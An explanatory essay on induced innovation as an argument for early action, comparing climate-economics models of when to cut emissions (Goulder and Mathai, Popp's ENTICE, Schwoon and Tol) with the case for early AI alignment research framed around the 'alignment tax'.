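# Induced innovation as a reason for early emissions cuts and early AI safety research

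## What is the argument, and which ideas does it rest on?

Induced innovation is technical progress brought about by prices, policy or deliberate effort. Climate economists took a close interest in it in the 1990s, when debating how soon countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions. If cutting emissions itself makes clean technology cheaper, a country that starts early reduces its emissions now and makes its later cuts cheaper. Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly about their field. Research now on making AI systems behave as people intend could make it cheaper to build systems that do so later, when AI is more powerful and more depends on it.

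The climate argument runs as follows:

1. Effort to reduce emissions now, whether it goes into research or into installing clean equipment, adds to a stock of knowledge.
2. That knowledge lowers the cost of reducing emissions later.
3. Without the effort the knowledge would not have come, or would have come much later.
4. So the effort should start early.

For AI, the corresponding steps are:

1. Research now on aligning AI systems, which means getting them to act as people intend, builds knowledge of how to do it.
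2. That knowledge lowers the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned equivalent.
3. The passage of time and the ordinary commercial development of AI would not have supplied the same knowledge.
4. So safety research should start early.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone in either case. Early effort uses money that could have earned a return elsewhere, and it relies on current tools, which are usually worse than those available ten years later. The savings from starting early have to be large enough to outweigh both disadvantages. Early effort can also take different forms, since a government can pay for solar research without closing any coal plants. Much of the climate dispute was about which kind of effort should come first.

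### The cost of cutting now and the cost of cutting later

Abatement is economists' term for reducing emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of avoiding one more ton, given how much a country already avoids. It normally rises with the size of the cut, because people take the cheap options first. A factory, for example, repairs its leaking steam pipes before it replaces its furnace. New knowledge lowers the marginal cost at each level of abatement, so a country that plans deep cuts saves the most.

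Economists compare paths of abatement over a century or more using integrated assessment models, which join a simplified economy to a simplified climate. William Nordhaus's DICE is a well-known example. In a later version, R&DICE, society can divert part of its output into research that reduces emissions per unit of output. A modeller can look for the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the air below a fixed limit, or for the path that maximizes the damage avoided minus the cost of abatement. In *Induced technological change and climate policy*, the Stanford economist Lawrence Goulder (2004) observed that until shortly before he wrote, nearly all national and global models fixed the rate of technical progress in advance, so technology improved at the same speed whatever a government did.

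These models compare costs at different dates by their present value. A cost X due in t years counts as X / (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 5 per cent, $100 due in thirty years counts as about $23, because $23 invested today would grow to $100 by then. A cut that costs $100 today is therefore cheaper to postpone for thirty years unless it would then cost more than $432, leaving aside the harm that the emissions do in the meantime. Discounting thus favours delay even if technology never improves, and the case for early action has to outweigh this effect.

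### Progress that comes anyway and progress that somebody causes

The British economist John Hicks stated the idea of induced innovation in 1932. He argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, the change is "itself a spur to invention", and specifically to invention that uses less of that input. High wages give firms a reason to develop machines that save labour. By the same logic, a carbon tax gives them a reason to develop processes that burn less fuel. Hicks did not explain how a price change leads to invention. Economists in the 1960s explained this by treating research as an investment that firms make for profit. Hicks's claim is also more about the direction of invention than the amount, so it doesn't settle whether a carbon tax produces additional inventors or only moves existing ones away from other work.

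Autonomous progress, by contrast, happens over time regardless of policy. Goulder separates the two by drawing three paths of abatement: one with no technological progress, one with autonomous progress only, and one with both autonomous and policy-induced progress. The argument for early effort depends on the difference between the last two paths. People often defend it by citing the total improvement since some starting date, which is larger because it includes autonomous progress. For example, the cost of wind power fell by a factor of eight between 1977 and the time of Goulder's review, but policy caused only part of that drop.

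Goulder identifies two market failures that make markets likely to supply too little clean technology. First, a firm that pays for research cannot keep all the benefit, since competitors learn from its results, so firms do less research than would be best for society. Second, the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they do to the climate, which shrinks the market for inventions that would replace them. We cannot infer from these failures how much more clean technology a given policy would produce, and Goulder acknowledges that nobody can precisely predict the return on such research.

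### Research and learning by doing

Knowledge can grow through research, which a society buys by paying scientists and engineers, or through learning by doing, in which producers find cheaper methods as they make and use a technology. Research can run ahead of any change in emissions. Learning by doing cannot, because it requires somebody to build the wind farm while wind farms are still expensive. The difference matters for timing: Goulder and Mathai found, as the IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* relates, that progress through research makes it preferable to leave more of the abatement for later. (The IPCC is the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change.)

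Economists usually describe learning by doing with a learning curve:

cost = c0 × (Q / Q0)^(−b)

Here c0 is the cost at the start, Q0 is the cumulative output at the start, Q is the cumulative output now, and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Suppose cumulative output doubles from Q to 2Q. Dividing the new cost by the old one gives

(2Q / Q0)^(−b) ÷ (Q / Q0)^(−b) = 2^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however much was produced before, because the other terms cancel. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling.

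Goulder gives 20 per cent as a typical learning rate for relatively new technologies, which means 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Alan Manne and Richard Richels used the same rate in a 2002 model that Goulder describes, with electricity starting at 9.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. One doubling of experience brings the cost to about 7.7 cents, a second to 6.1 and a third to 4.9. Manne and Richels also set a floor on the cost, at 5.5 cents in their pessimistic case and 3.5 cents in their optimistic one. The cost reaches the higher floor after two and a half doublings and the lower one after about four and a half, by which point producers have made some 23 times the initial output.

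The curve appeals to people who favour early action because each doubling requires as much new output as all earlier output combined. A thousand solar panels lower the cost far more when only a thousand exist than when a million do. But when output grows steadily, the curve cannot show whether experience caused the fall in cost or the knowledge would have come anyway. If cumulative output doubles every four years and cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, cost falls by about 5.4 per cent a year. A technology that improved at that rate without any help from experience would produce the same curve, so the third premise needs other evidence.

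### The dispute of 1996 and 1997

The debate over timing intensified with an article in *Nature*, *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996). An IPCC working group had drawn illustrative paths for stabilising carbon dioxide at levels between 350 and 750 parts per million, without trying to determine whether the emissions they implied were a realistic way out of dependence on fossil fuels. The article drew new paths that took the economy into account, though only qualitatively. In Goulder's account, it concluded that modest cuts in the near term and larger ones later would be cheaper, because future costs are discounted, because power stations and factories last for decades and closing them early wastes what they could still have produced, and because better technology would make the same cuts cheaper in future.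 Goulder points out that the analysis covered only autonomous technological progress, not induced innovation.

Michael Grubb, a British energy economist, attacked the treatment of technology. He argued that technology improves in large part because emissions are cut, since firms develop low-carbon equipment when they need it or expect to sell it. A government that waits for cheap technology before it acts may then wait a long time, because waiting removes firms' reason to develop it. Grubb's paper appeared alongside one by Richels, Edmonds, Gruenspecht and Wigley in the proceedings of a 1996 workshop, *Climate Change* (Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1996), and later in a journal as *Technologies, energy systems and the timing of CO2 emissions abatement* (Grubb, 1997). In a later overview, *The Timing of CO2 Emissions Abatement* (1998), he argued that every economic argument for deferring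 limits on emissions has a counterpart in favour of rapid abatement.

That claim is about which considerations exist, and it does not settle how much they matter. According to the IPCC's cautious summary, Grubb and others on his side concluded that mitigation can move from the future towards the present "under appropriate circumstances", which included inertia in the energy system, uncertainty, and a wish to keep a low ceiling such as 450 parts per million within reach.

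Arnulf Grübler and Sabine Messner took a position between the two camps. Working at IIASA, the Austrian institute that had hosted the workshop, they repeated the analysis of Wigley and his co-authors with a model that coupled the carbon cycle to the energy system. In *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* they reported that their results agreed with the earlier ones, but they drew a different lesson because they regarded technical progress as a product of economic activity. They argued that early action was necessary, but that it could consist of more research and demonstration projects instead of drastic cuts, so that later cuts would be affordable. This is the position in the climate debate closest to the AI argument, whose proponents also want the research to come first.

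### The alignment tax

In the AI argument, the alignment tax takes the place of the abatement cost. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a website that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This cost need not be money. It may be developers' time, additional computing power or weaker performance. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the opposite extreme, alignment would make a system useless, and the choice would be between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

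*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, defines the alignment tax more narrowly. It calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and treats the tax as a loss of performance, since aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. The researchers measured this loss by giving the same language models the same programming problems with and without a long prompt of exemplary conversations, then comparing the scores. The prompt lowered the largest models' scores little or not at all, but the researchers warned that more intensive methods might reduce performance more.

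Jan Leike, who was leading alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than the unaligned one. Leike proposed measuring it as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs when running to match the unaligned one. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100 per cent. (By the same rule, writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks adds 30 per cent, though Leike gives 40.) A development tax covers researchers' time, the compute for alignment training, and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

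Each form matters more to some organisations than to others. Leike estimated that even a 10 per cent performance tax may be prohibitive for a company whose customers can switch easily. A laboratory that uses AI systems to do alignment research might tolerate a tax many times larger. Delay is harmful in both cases, because if alignment work cannot keep pace with more capable systems, the remaining option is to slow AI development down, which Leike considered a very difficult coordination problem.

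The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments pay it when they accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also counts coordination that would let a group of developers pay together what none would pay alone. To reduce the tax, researchers can speed up the kinds of AI that they already know how to align, or look for an aligned version of whatever kind developers are using, with a tax small enough that developers will accept it.

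Induced innovation concerns the second response directly, and it helps the first, because more developers will accept a small tax than a large one. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that Christiano's tax applies to alignment, meaning getting a system to try to do what people want, and not to competence. A company that makes its product more capable because customers demand it has not thereby lowered the alignment tax.

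How much early research reduces later work depends on whether its results last. Leike thought researchers might find a method that works for systems of any capability, which they would need to discover only once, or that each new generation of systems might need its own alignment work. He expected existing techniques to fail at some point, particularly once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and he noted that the infrastructure for evaluating such tasks with AI's help was still being developed. He still concluded that alignment work should start as early as possible. That advice is easiest to defend if what researchers learn from today's systems also applies to later ones.

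## Does induced innovation favour cutting emissions early?

Induced innovation makes a climate target cheaper to reach, but it can also give a country a reason to postpone some of its cuts. Goulder and Mathai's *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (2000) compares the cheapest path of abatement when policy can speed up technical progress with the cheapest path when it cannot. The effect on timing depends on where the knowledge comes from. If it comes from research, some abatement should move from the present to the future, but if it comes from learning by doing, the theory gives no general answer. They report that the cheapest path changes little in either case, though its cost can fall a great deal.

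### The planner's problem

The model has a single decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner chooses how much the world abates and how much research it pays for. In the simpler version of the problem, the planner has to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide below a fixed limit from some future year onwards and wants to do so as cheaply as possible. Schwoon and Tol (2006), in *Optimal CO2-abatement with Socio-economic Inertia and Induced Technological Change*, who later extended the model, set out the task in slightly different symbols as follows:

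minimize the present value, over all future years, of C(A, H, E) + pI

A is the year's abatement, H is the stock of knowledge, and E is the emissions that would occur without any policy. C is the cost of abating, I is the amount of research, and p is the price of a unit of research.

Two stocks link one year to the next. The stock of carbon dioxide in the air, S, changes according to

dS/dt = E − A − δS

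Emissions that nobody abates add to the stock, and oceans and plants remove a fraction δ of it each year. The stock of knowledge changes according to

dH/dt = αH + θΨ(I, H)

The term αH is autonomous progress. The function Ψ gives the new knowledge that research produces, and each additional unit of research produces less than the one before. Existing knowledge can make discovery easier, because researchers build on earlier work, or harder, because the easy discoveries are gone. The parameter θ sets the strength of induced innovation, and when it is zero, knowledge grows only through autonomous progress, whatever the planner does. To represent learning by doing, Goulder and Mathai replace research, I, with abatement, A, inside Ψ and drop the cost of research, so knowledge becomes a free by-product of abatement.

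As usual, the marginal cost of abatement rises with the size of the cut and falls as knowledge grows. A cut of a given size is also cheaper when there are more emissions to cut from. In the simulations, cost rises with the cube of abatement and halves each time knowledge doubles. Cost goes to infinity as abatement approaches total emissions, so no technology in the model can replace all fossil fuel at a finite price.

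The solution depends on the shadow cost of carbon, τ, which is the amount by which one more ton of emissions today raises the cost of the whole programme. The planner abates until the marginal abatement cost equals τ. In a market economy with no other failures, a government could get firms to do the same by taxing emissions at τ, so Goulder and Mathai also call it the optimal carbon tax. Until the limit takes effect, this tax rises each year at the rate r + δ, where r is the discount rate. A ton emitted early has partly left the air by the deadline, and money not spent on abating it earns interest in the meantime, so the planner will pay less to avoid an early ton than a late one.

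The planner likewise buys research until the cost of the last unit equals the value of the abatement costs that the resulting knowledge will save later. Under learning by doing, abatement itself produces knowledge. The planner therefore subtracts the value of that knowledge from the marginal abatement cost before comparing the result with the tax τ, and so abates beyond the point where the marginal cost alone equals τ.

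### Why the tax falls and some abatement waits

If θ rises from zero, policy can speed up progress, which makes future abatement cheaper. Under a fixed limit, a ton emitted today requires more abatement later. Because that abatement now costs less, today's ton adds less to the cost of the programme, and the tax τ falls. The tax still rises at the rate r + δ, so it is lower by the same percentage in every year before the deadline. Goulder and Mathai prove this by contradiction. If the tax and knowledge were both higher, abatement would be higher in every year, and the planner would pay for more abatement than the target requires.

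In the other version of the problem, the planner has no fixed limit and weighs the cost of abatement against the damage it avoids. Here the tax falls only if damage rises at an increasing rate as carbon dioxide accumulates, a further condition that Goulder and Mathai state in the abstract of the journal version, *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change*. Cheaper abatement leads the planner to abate more in total, which leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, so an additional ton does less harm.

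A lower tax does not always mean less abatement, because the same tax buys more when technology is cheaper. For research-driven innovation the change in abatement in a given year is

dA/dθ = (dτ/dθ − C_AH × dH/dθ) / C_AA

The term dτ/dθ is the fall in the tax, which reduces abatement. C_AH is the effect of knowledge on the marginal abatement cost. It is negative and has a minus sign in front, so the growth of knowledge increases abatement. C_AA, in the denominator, measures how steeply marginal cost rises with abatement. In the first year, research has not yet added to the stock of knowledge, so only the fall in the tax has an effect and abatement goes down. Later, when knowledge has grown, abatement can rise above the path it would otherwise have followed, so research moves abatement from the present to the future.

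Learning by doing adds a positive term to the numerator, even in the first year, equal to the value of the knowledge that an additional ton of abatement produces. This is a reason to abate earlier, but cheaper cuts in the future are a reason to wait, so the best timing depends on which effect is larger.

### A two-period example

A planner with only two dates shows how the two forces compare. Total abatement must be 10 units, a1 now and a2 later. The present value of the cost is

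½a1² + d × k × ½a2²

where d is the discount factor and k is the cost of later abatement relative to today's. The marginal cost is a1 now and, in present value, dka2 later. The planner sets the two equal. If d and k are both 1, the planner abates 5 units at each date, at a total cost of 25.

Suppose research halves k. The condition becomes a1 = ½a2, so a1 falls to 3.33 and a2 rises to 6.67. The cost falls from 25 to 16.67, so the research is worth buying at any price below 8.33. If the planner had kept both a1 and a2 at 5, the cost would still have fallen by 6.25. Three quarters of the saving therefore comes from doing the same work with better technology, and the rest comes from shifting work from a1 to a2.

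Suppose instead that later costs fall through experience, with k = 1 − 0.05a1. The planner abates 4.72 units now and 5.28 later. Learning by doing reduces early abatement, even though early abatement is the only source of knowledge. With more discounting, the result reverses. If d is 0.4, the planner abates 2.86 units now without learning and 2.92 with it.

| Case | Abatement now | Abatement later | Carbon tax now | Total cost |
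|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, no innovation | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| d = 1, research halves k | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 16.67, before research costs |
| d = 1, learning by doing | 4.72 | 5.28 | 4.03 | 21.79 |
| d = 0.4, no innovation | 2.86 | 7.14 | 2.86 | 14.29 |
| d = 0.4, learning by doing | 2.92 | 7.08 | 2.42 | 12.82 |

The tax is lower with innovation in every case. In the last row it falls from 2.86 to 2.42 while early abatement rises, because the planner now counts the value of experience on top of the tax.

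A short calculation shows when learning brings abatement forward. Write k = 1 − g × a1, where g is small, and start from the plan that is best without learning. Ordinary costs balance there, so the planner loses almost nothing by moving one small unit of abatement from later to now. Learning changes the sum in two ways. The unit no longer needed later would have been cheaper than before, and this reduces the gain from moving it by d × g × a1 × a2. The experience it provides lowers the cost of everything still to be done, which is worth d × g × ½a2². The move pays if

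½a2² > a1 × a2, which means a2 > 2a1

So when learning is weak, early abatement rises only if later abatement is more than twice the early amount. In this example that requires d to be below one half, which at a discount rate of 5 per cent means the two dates must be more than about 14 years apart.

The factor of two comes from costs that rise with the square of abatement. If they rose with the cube, later abatement would have to be more than three times the early amount. The general reason for a threshold is that experience is valuable in proportion to the abatement that remains. Learning therefore strengthens the case for early cuts most when a country plans to leave nearly all its abatement for later, and less when it already plans to do half now.

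### How large the effects are

Goulder and Mathai used simulations to estimate realistic magnitudes, which the example does not show. In their central case the limit is 550 parts per million by 2200, roughly double the level before industrialization, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Innovation lowers the cost of meeting that limit by about 30 per cent, according to Goulder. The saving is 7 per cent with a limit of 838 parts per million and 51 per cent with a limit of 350, because stricter limits require more abatement, which makes cheaper abatement more valuable.

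The 30 per cent saving is partly an assumption. Schwoon and Tol report that Goulder and Mathai set the productivity of research so that abatement costs would fall by about that much. The comparison between strict and loose limits is more informative, since the same productivity produces very different savings under the two.

When the planner weighs costs against damages, the benefits of innovation nearly disappear. Research lowers abatement costs by 2.3 per cent and raises the net benefits of climate policy by 0.7 per cent. The planner lets carbon dioxide reach 838 parts per million, against 890 in 2200 with no policy, so there is little abatement for better technology to make cheaper. A planner who expected greater damage would cut more and gain more from innovation. Coppens et al. (2024) estimated the rates of technical change built into the main policy models and found that technical change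 has large effects on the best policy, whether the aim is to meet a limit or to balance costs and benefits. They count all technical change, including autonomous progress, so their result does not directly contradict the small figures for induced innovation.

Accounts of how induced innovation affects the timing of abatement seem to conflict. Goulder and Mathai call the effect "very weak" in the abstract of their 1998 working paper and "very slight" in *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change*. Goulder later wrote that under a fixed limit, a little more abatement happens in the future, but the shift is "almost imperceptible". Yet Schwoon and Tol write that learning by doing strongly increases early abatement in a wide range of Goulder and Mathai's simulations.

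Both descriptions can be right, because Schwoon and Tol look at the percentage change in abatement at the very start, while Goulder and Mathai describe a path that runs for two centuries or more. Under the fixed limit, the planner cuts only about 0.8 per cent of emissions in the first year. If learning raised that by a quarter, the cut would be 1 per cent, too small a change to notice on a graph of the whole path. When Schwoon and Tol reran the model with their own projection of emissions, learning raised abatement until about 2030 and lowered it afterwards.

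However, Goulder and Mathai found that learning lowers initial abatement by 8.88 per cent with a limit of 350 parts per million, the only exact figure that Schwoon and Tol quote from their results on learning. Schwoon and Tol's rerun gave a fall of 7.49 per cent, and early abatement also fell with a limit of 450. The two-period rule suggests a reason. A strict limit forces the planner to cut heavily from the start, so the later cuts are too small relative to the early ones for experience to justify cutting more now.

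The 1998 working paper and the 2000 journal article differ more over how much the planner abates in total when there is no fixed limit. In the working paper's abstract, the effect of innovation on total abatement is generally small, especially when knowledge comes from research. In the article's abstract, it "can be large", especially with learning by doing. Learning may therefore be a better argument for larger cuts than for earlier ones.

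### What happens when change is slow

In Goulder and Mathai's model, the planner can double abatement from one year to the next at no additional cost. In reality, cars and refrigerators last at least ten years, power stations and grids 30 to 50, and buildings and transport routes many decades or even centuries. A country that cuts emissions quickly has to scrap some of these early, a constraint economists call inertia.

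In a 1997 *Nature* article, *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade represented inertia by adding a cost for changing the level of abatement quickly. According to Schwoon and Tol, the results showed that greater inertia calls for more abatement at the start, because starting early can avoid an expensive rush later. Ha-Duong and his colleagues left learning by doing out of their model, but supposed that including it would strengthen the case for early cuts.

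Schwoon and Tol tested that supposition by adding a cost proportional to the square of the yearly change in abatement to Goulder and Mathai's model. They then reduced the ordinary costs of abatement so that the total cost without induced innovation stayed the same. In their central case, the costs of change make up about 33 per cent of all costs over the first century, compared with 18 per cent with low inertia and 55 per cent with high inertia.

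Inertia affected early abatement much more than innovation did. Moving from low to high inertia raised abatement at the start by about 0.3 billion tons of carbon a year and lowered it by about 0.5 billion around 2075. Research still reduced early abatement, but in the central case only half as much as without inertia. Learning by doing hardly changed abatement until about 2025 and reduced it slightly after that. Under some assumptions, such as a discount rate of 2.5 per cent or learning twice as strong, it lowered abatement from the start. With a limit of 450 parts per million, it did so in every variation Schwoon and Tol tried.

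Inertia and learning are both arguments for cutting emissions early, but their effects don't simply add together. Schwoon and Tol explain that inertia has already raised early abatement and learning has diminishing returns, so further early cuts produce little extra learning. Meanwhile, the prospect of cheap abatement later remains a reason to wait.

The same thing happens in the two-period example, even though each unit of experience there adds as much learning as the last. With d = 0.4 and no learning, adding a cost of 0.1 × (a2 − a1)² for the change between the two dates raises the planner's early abatement from 2.86 units to 3.64. Later abatement is then 6.36, less than twice the early amount, so learning slightly reduces early abatement, to 3.61. The same learning increased early abatement when there was no inertia.

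Inertia does much less to the savings from innovation. Schwoon and Tol give these reductions in the total discounted cost of staying below each limit:

| Limit in parts per million | Research, no inertia | Research, with inertia | Learning, no inertia | Learning, with inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 16.1% | 13.4% | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| 550 | 22.5% | 20.2% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| 450 | 30.6% | 28.9% | 37.4% | 36.1% |
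| 350 | 43.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 37.6% |

Without induced innovation, meeting the 550 limit costs about $400 billion in present value. Learning brings this down to about $270 billion. As in the two-period example, most of the saving comes from the lower cost of each ton abated, and little from changing when the abatement happens.

These results depend on how Schwoon and Tol represent inertia. Their planner can choose any level of abatement in the first period without paying for the change, which exaggerates how much abatement is worth doing at the start. They concluded from runs without discounting that the desire for a smoother path also matters, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. They also assume that knowledge makes clean equipment cheaper but doesn't make it cheaper to replace old equipment quickly. This almost guarantees that innovation has less influence on timing, because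 it affects only part of the cost. Their model also makes change expensive but doesn't limit its speed. Manne and Richels did limit the speed in a 2004 model, and found that learning saved almost nothing under strict limits because most of the cost came from closing power stations and factories early.

Grubb, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* that many models that weigh costs against damages tend to defer action because they leave out inertia and treat technical progress as independent of policy. In their own model, which also includes path dependence, stronger early action may greatly reduce both climate damage and the long-run cost of abatement. They agree with Schwoon and Tol that a planner who ignores inertia will probably start too slowly, but they expect much greater benefits from the knowledge gained through early action.

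### Early research and early abatement

Goulder points out that the best policy in every simulation he reviewed includes some immediate abatement, although most abatement comes later. The immediate cuts are small. In his model with Mathai, the planner cuts world emissions of about 7 billion tons of carbon by about 0.8 per cent in the first year under a fixed limit, and by about 0.48 per cent when balancing costs and benefits. For comparison, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut by about 2 per cent a year relative to their projected emissions.

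In Goulder and Mathai's cost function, the first ton of abatement costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing now however cheap later abatement becomes. The reason for starting at once therefore has little to do with innovation. For example, leaking pipes are worth repairing today even if solar power will be nearly free in thirty years. In the two-period example with d = 1, the planner would still abate 0.91 units now even if research made later abatement ten times cheaper.

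A planner who postpones abatement because research will make it cheaper has to pay for that research first. In Goulder and Mathai's model, research begins immediately because the first units cost very little and add the most knowledge. The plan therefore combines early research with less early abatement. Grübler and Messner recommended much the same combination in the 1990s.

A government can even start the research before it taxes anyone. Goulder describes a simulation of the American economy, built with Stephen Schneider, in which the government introduces a carbon tax of $25 a ton ten years from now. If it announces the tax today, energy companies that do not rely on fossil fuels expand their research at once, spreading the cost of hiring scientists and installing equipment over more years. With the tax adjusted to keep total emissions the same, the announcement reduces the cost to the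 economy from $273 billion to $181 billion, about a third. The saving depends on companies believing the announcement, and governments often change their plans over ten years.

Early research cannot fully replace abatement. Schneider and Goulder compared ways of reducing American emissions by 15 per cent over a century. Research subsidies alone cost about ten times as much as subsidies combined with a carbon tax, while a tax alone cost about the same as the combination. A subsidy helps companies invent clean technology, but a company that can burn coal without paying for the damage has little reason to use that technology.

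The economic case is therefore stronger for early research than for early abatement, and the argument about AI safety mainly calls for early research. The case for early abatement in these models comes mostly from a strict limit, a low discount rate and inertia. Learning by doing strengthens that case when the planned early cuts are small compared with the later ones, but can weaken it when the early cuts are already large.

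## Why do climate models disagree about how much it matters?

Economists who include induced innovation in climate models disagree widely about its value. Sue Wing (2003), in *Induced Technical Change and the Cost of Climate Policy*, reports that it makes a negligible difference to the benefits of climate policy in Nordhaus's 2002 model. In Manne and Richels's 2002 model, learning by doing lowers the cost of abatement by 42 to 72 per cent. David Popp (2003), in *ENTICE*, quotes that range and attributes much of the disagreement to crowding out, the loss of other research when energy research grows.

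### How knowledge replaces fuel in ENTICE

Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, extended DICE with an energy sector in which research responds to prices. In the model, producing goods requires energy services such as heat and motion. These can come from burning fossil fuel, but research can reduce the fuel needed to produce the same goods. A carbon tax encourages this research.

Knowledge grows from one decade to the next as follows:

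H(now) = (1 − δ) × H(before) + a × R^b × H^φ

H is the stock of energy knowledge, R is spending on energy research, and δ is the fraction of knowledge that becomes obsolete, which is zero in Popp's main case. The last term is the new knowledge that research produces, which depends on a scale factor, a, and two exponents, which Popp sets at b = 0.18 and φ = 0.53.

With these values, doubling research spending produces only 13 per cent more new knowledge, since 2^0.18 is about 1.13. Doubling the existing stock of knowledge makes the same spending 44 per cent more productive, but the stock is then twice as large, so its percentage growth falls by about 28 per cent. Each doubling is therefore harder to achieve than the one before.

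Knowledge and fuel combine to give energy services, E:

E = (s × H^ρ + (F / Φ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is fossil fuel and s is another scale factor. Φ is the carbon released per unit of energy services. It falls over time whatever the policy, so it represents autonomous progress. Popp kept 80 per cent of the autonomous progress in DICE, because some of the decline in emissions comes from changes that energy research does not explain, such as switching from coal to gas. The exponent ρ measures how easily knowledge replaces fuel, and a value of 1 would make them perfect substitutes. Popp's value of 0.41 gives an elasticity of substitution of 1 / (1 − 0.41), or about 1.7. If fuel becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to knowledge, the economy raises its ratio of knowledge to fuel by about 1.7 per cent.

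Popp chose these numbers to match his own studies of energy patents, in which patenting rose by about 3.5 per cent in the long run when energy prices rose by 10 per cent.

Popp models firms' underinvestment in research by assuming that energy research stops when its return to society is still four times the return on ordinary investment.

The high return on research also raises the cost of crowding out other research. If energy companies hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on medicines, society loses research that would have been worth four times as much as ordinary investment. Popp assumes that each dollar of energy research displaces 50 cents of other research. He therefore subtracts four times that amount, or two dollars, from the world's investment in buildings and machinery, in addition to the dollar the energy research itself costs.

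The evidence for 50 per cent is weak. Popp compared energy research with other research by American industry between 1972 and 1998, allowing for economic growth. He estimated that each additional dollar of energy research was associated with 41 cents less of other research. But the standard error was $1.09, so the data are consistent with anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out.

### What Popp found

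Popp simulated each climate policy twice, once letting research respond to the carbon tax and once holding research at the level it would have reached without any climate policy. The difference between the runs therefore excludes progress that would have happened without the policy.

When the planner balances the cost of abatement against the damage avoided, the policy is worth $1.74 trillion if research is held fixed and $1.88 trillion if research can respond. Induced innovation therefore makes the policy 8.3 per cent more valuable. The policy produces a net gain in both runs, so a model without induced innovation understates a benefit, although Popp's abstract says that ignoring induced innovation overstates the policy's welfare costs by 8.3 per cent. The journal version, *ENTICE* (Popp, 2004), gives 9.4 per cent and keeps the wording about costs.

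Induced innovation barely changes the policy itself. The best carbon tax in 2005 is $10.16 a ton with it and $10.17 without it. With it, the planner cuts emissions by 3.2 per cent instead of 3.1 per cent in 2005, and by 15.4 per cent instead of 15.2 per cent in 2105. After a century, the temperature is 0.04 per cent lower. When Popp held emissions the same in both runs, the gain was still 8.1 per cent, so nearly all of the gain comes from making the same cuts more cheaply.

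These effects are small because the policy induces little research. A tax of about $10 is only 3.5 per cent of the price of carbon fuel, and research changes by a much smaller percentage than the price does. The policy raises spending on energy research in 2005 from $13.14 billion to $13.34 billion. In the main case, however, knowledge never becomes obsolete, so small additions build up over the three centuries the model covers.

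Most of the benefit comes late because research costs money immediately but saves fuel over many decades. The cumulative gain from the policy is lower with induced innovation than without it until about 2125. An additional $1 billion of energy research in 1995 makes the world poorer at first but eventually $5.12 billion better off. If a tenth of all knowledge becomes obsolete each decade, the 8.3 per cent falls to 7.1 per cent when research expands to replace the lost knowledge, and to 4.4 per cent when it does not.

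Popp also tested a much stricter policy, which holds world emissions at their 1995 level. In his model, this policy produces a net loss of $7.84 trillion if research is fixed and $7.40 trillion if research responds to the policy. The response reduces the loss by only 5.6 per cent, and Popp concludes that innovation has a more limited effect under strict policies because they induce more research, which crowds out more of other investment. In dollars, though, the saving is about $0.44 trillion, three times as much as under the milder policy. This is consistent with Goulder and Mathai's finding that a strict limit makes innovation more valuable.

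### What energy research displaces

Popp repeated the milder policy with different amounts of crowding out. The gains are in trillions of 1990 dollars:

| Other research lost per dollar of energy research | Gain from policy, research fixed | Gain from policy, research responds | Increase due to induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.89 | 43.6% |
| 50 cents | 1.74 | 1.88 | 8.3% |
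| One dollar | 1.84 | 1.88 | 2.1% |

The last column supports Popp's view that crowding out is the most important assumption. But the policy is worth about $1.9 trillion in every row when research can respond, so the 43.6 per cent gain is large mainly because the policy is worth much less in that row when research is fixed. A likely reason is that when research displaces nothing, the world does more of it even without a climate policy, which leaves less for the policy to achieve. In a version where Popp kept energy research at the amounts in his main case, the gain ranged only from 7.6 per cent with complete crowding out to 9.5 per cent with none.

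Popp (2004), in *ENTICE-BR*, gives a reason to expect at least some crowding out. Scientists and engineers need years of training, so a country cannot quickly find more of them when it wants more energy research. Some of any extra funding therefore raises the pay of existing researchers, as a 1998 study by Austan Goolsbee found for research subsidies.

Nordhaus assumed complete crowding out by fixing the total amount of research in the economy. He also assumed that production needs a fixed amount of carbon energy at any given level of knowledge, so firms cannot use more labour or machinery to save fuel. This let him compare innovation with ordinary substitution, and he concluded that substitution matters more for reducing emissions. According to Sue Wing, Nordhaus thought there was too little energy research to make much difference unless its social returns were implausibly high.

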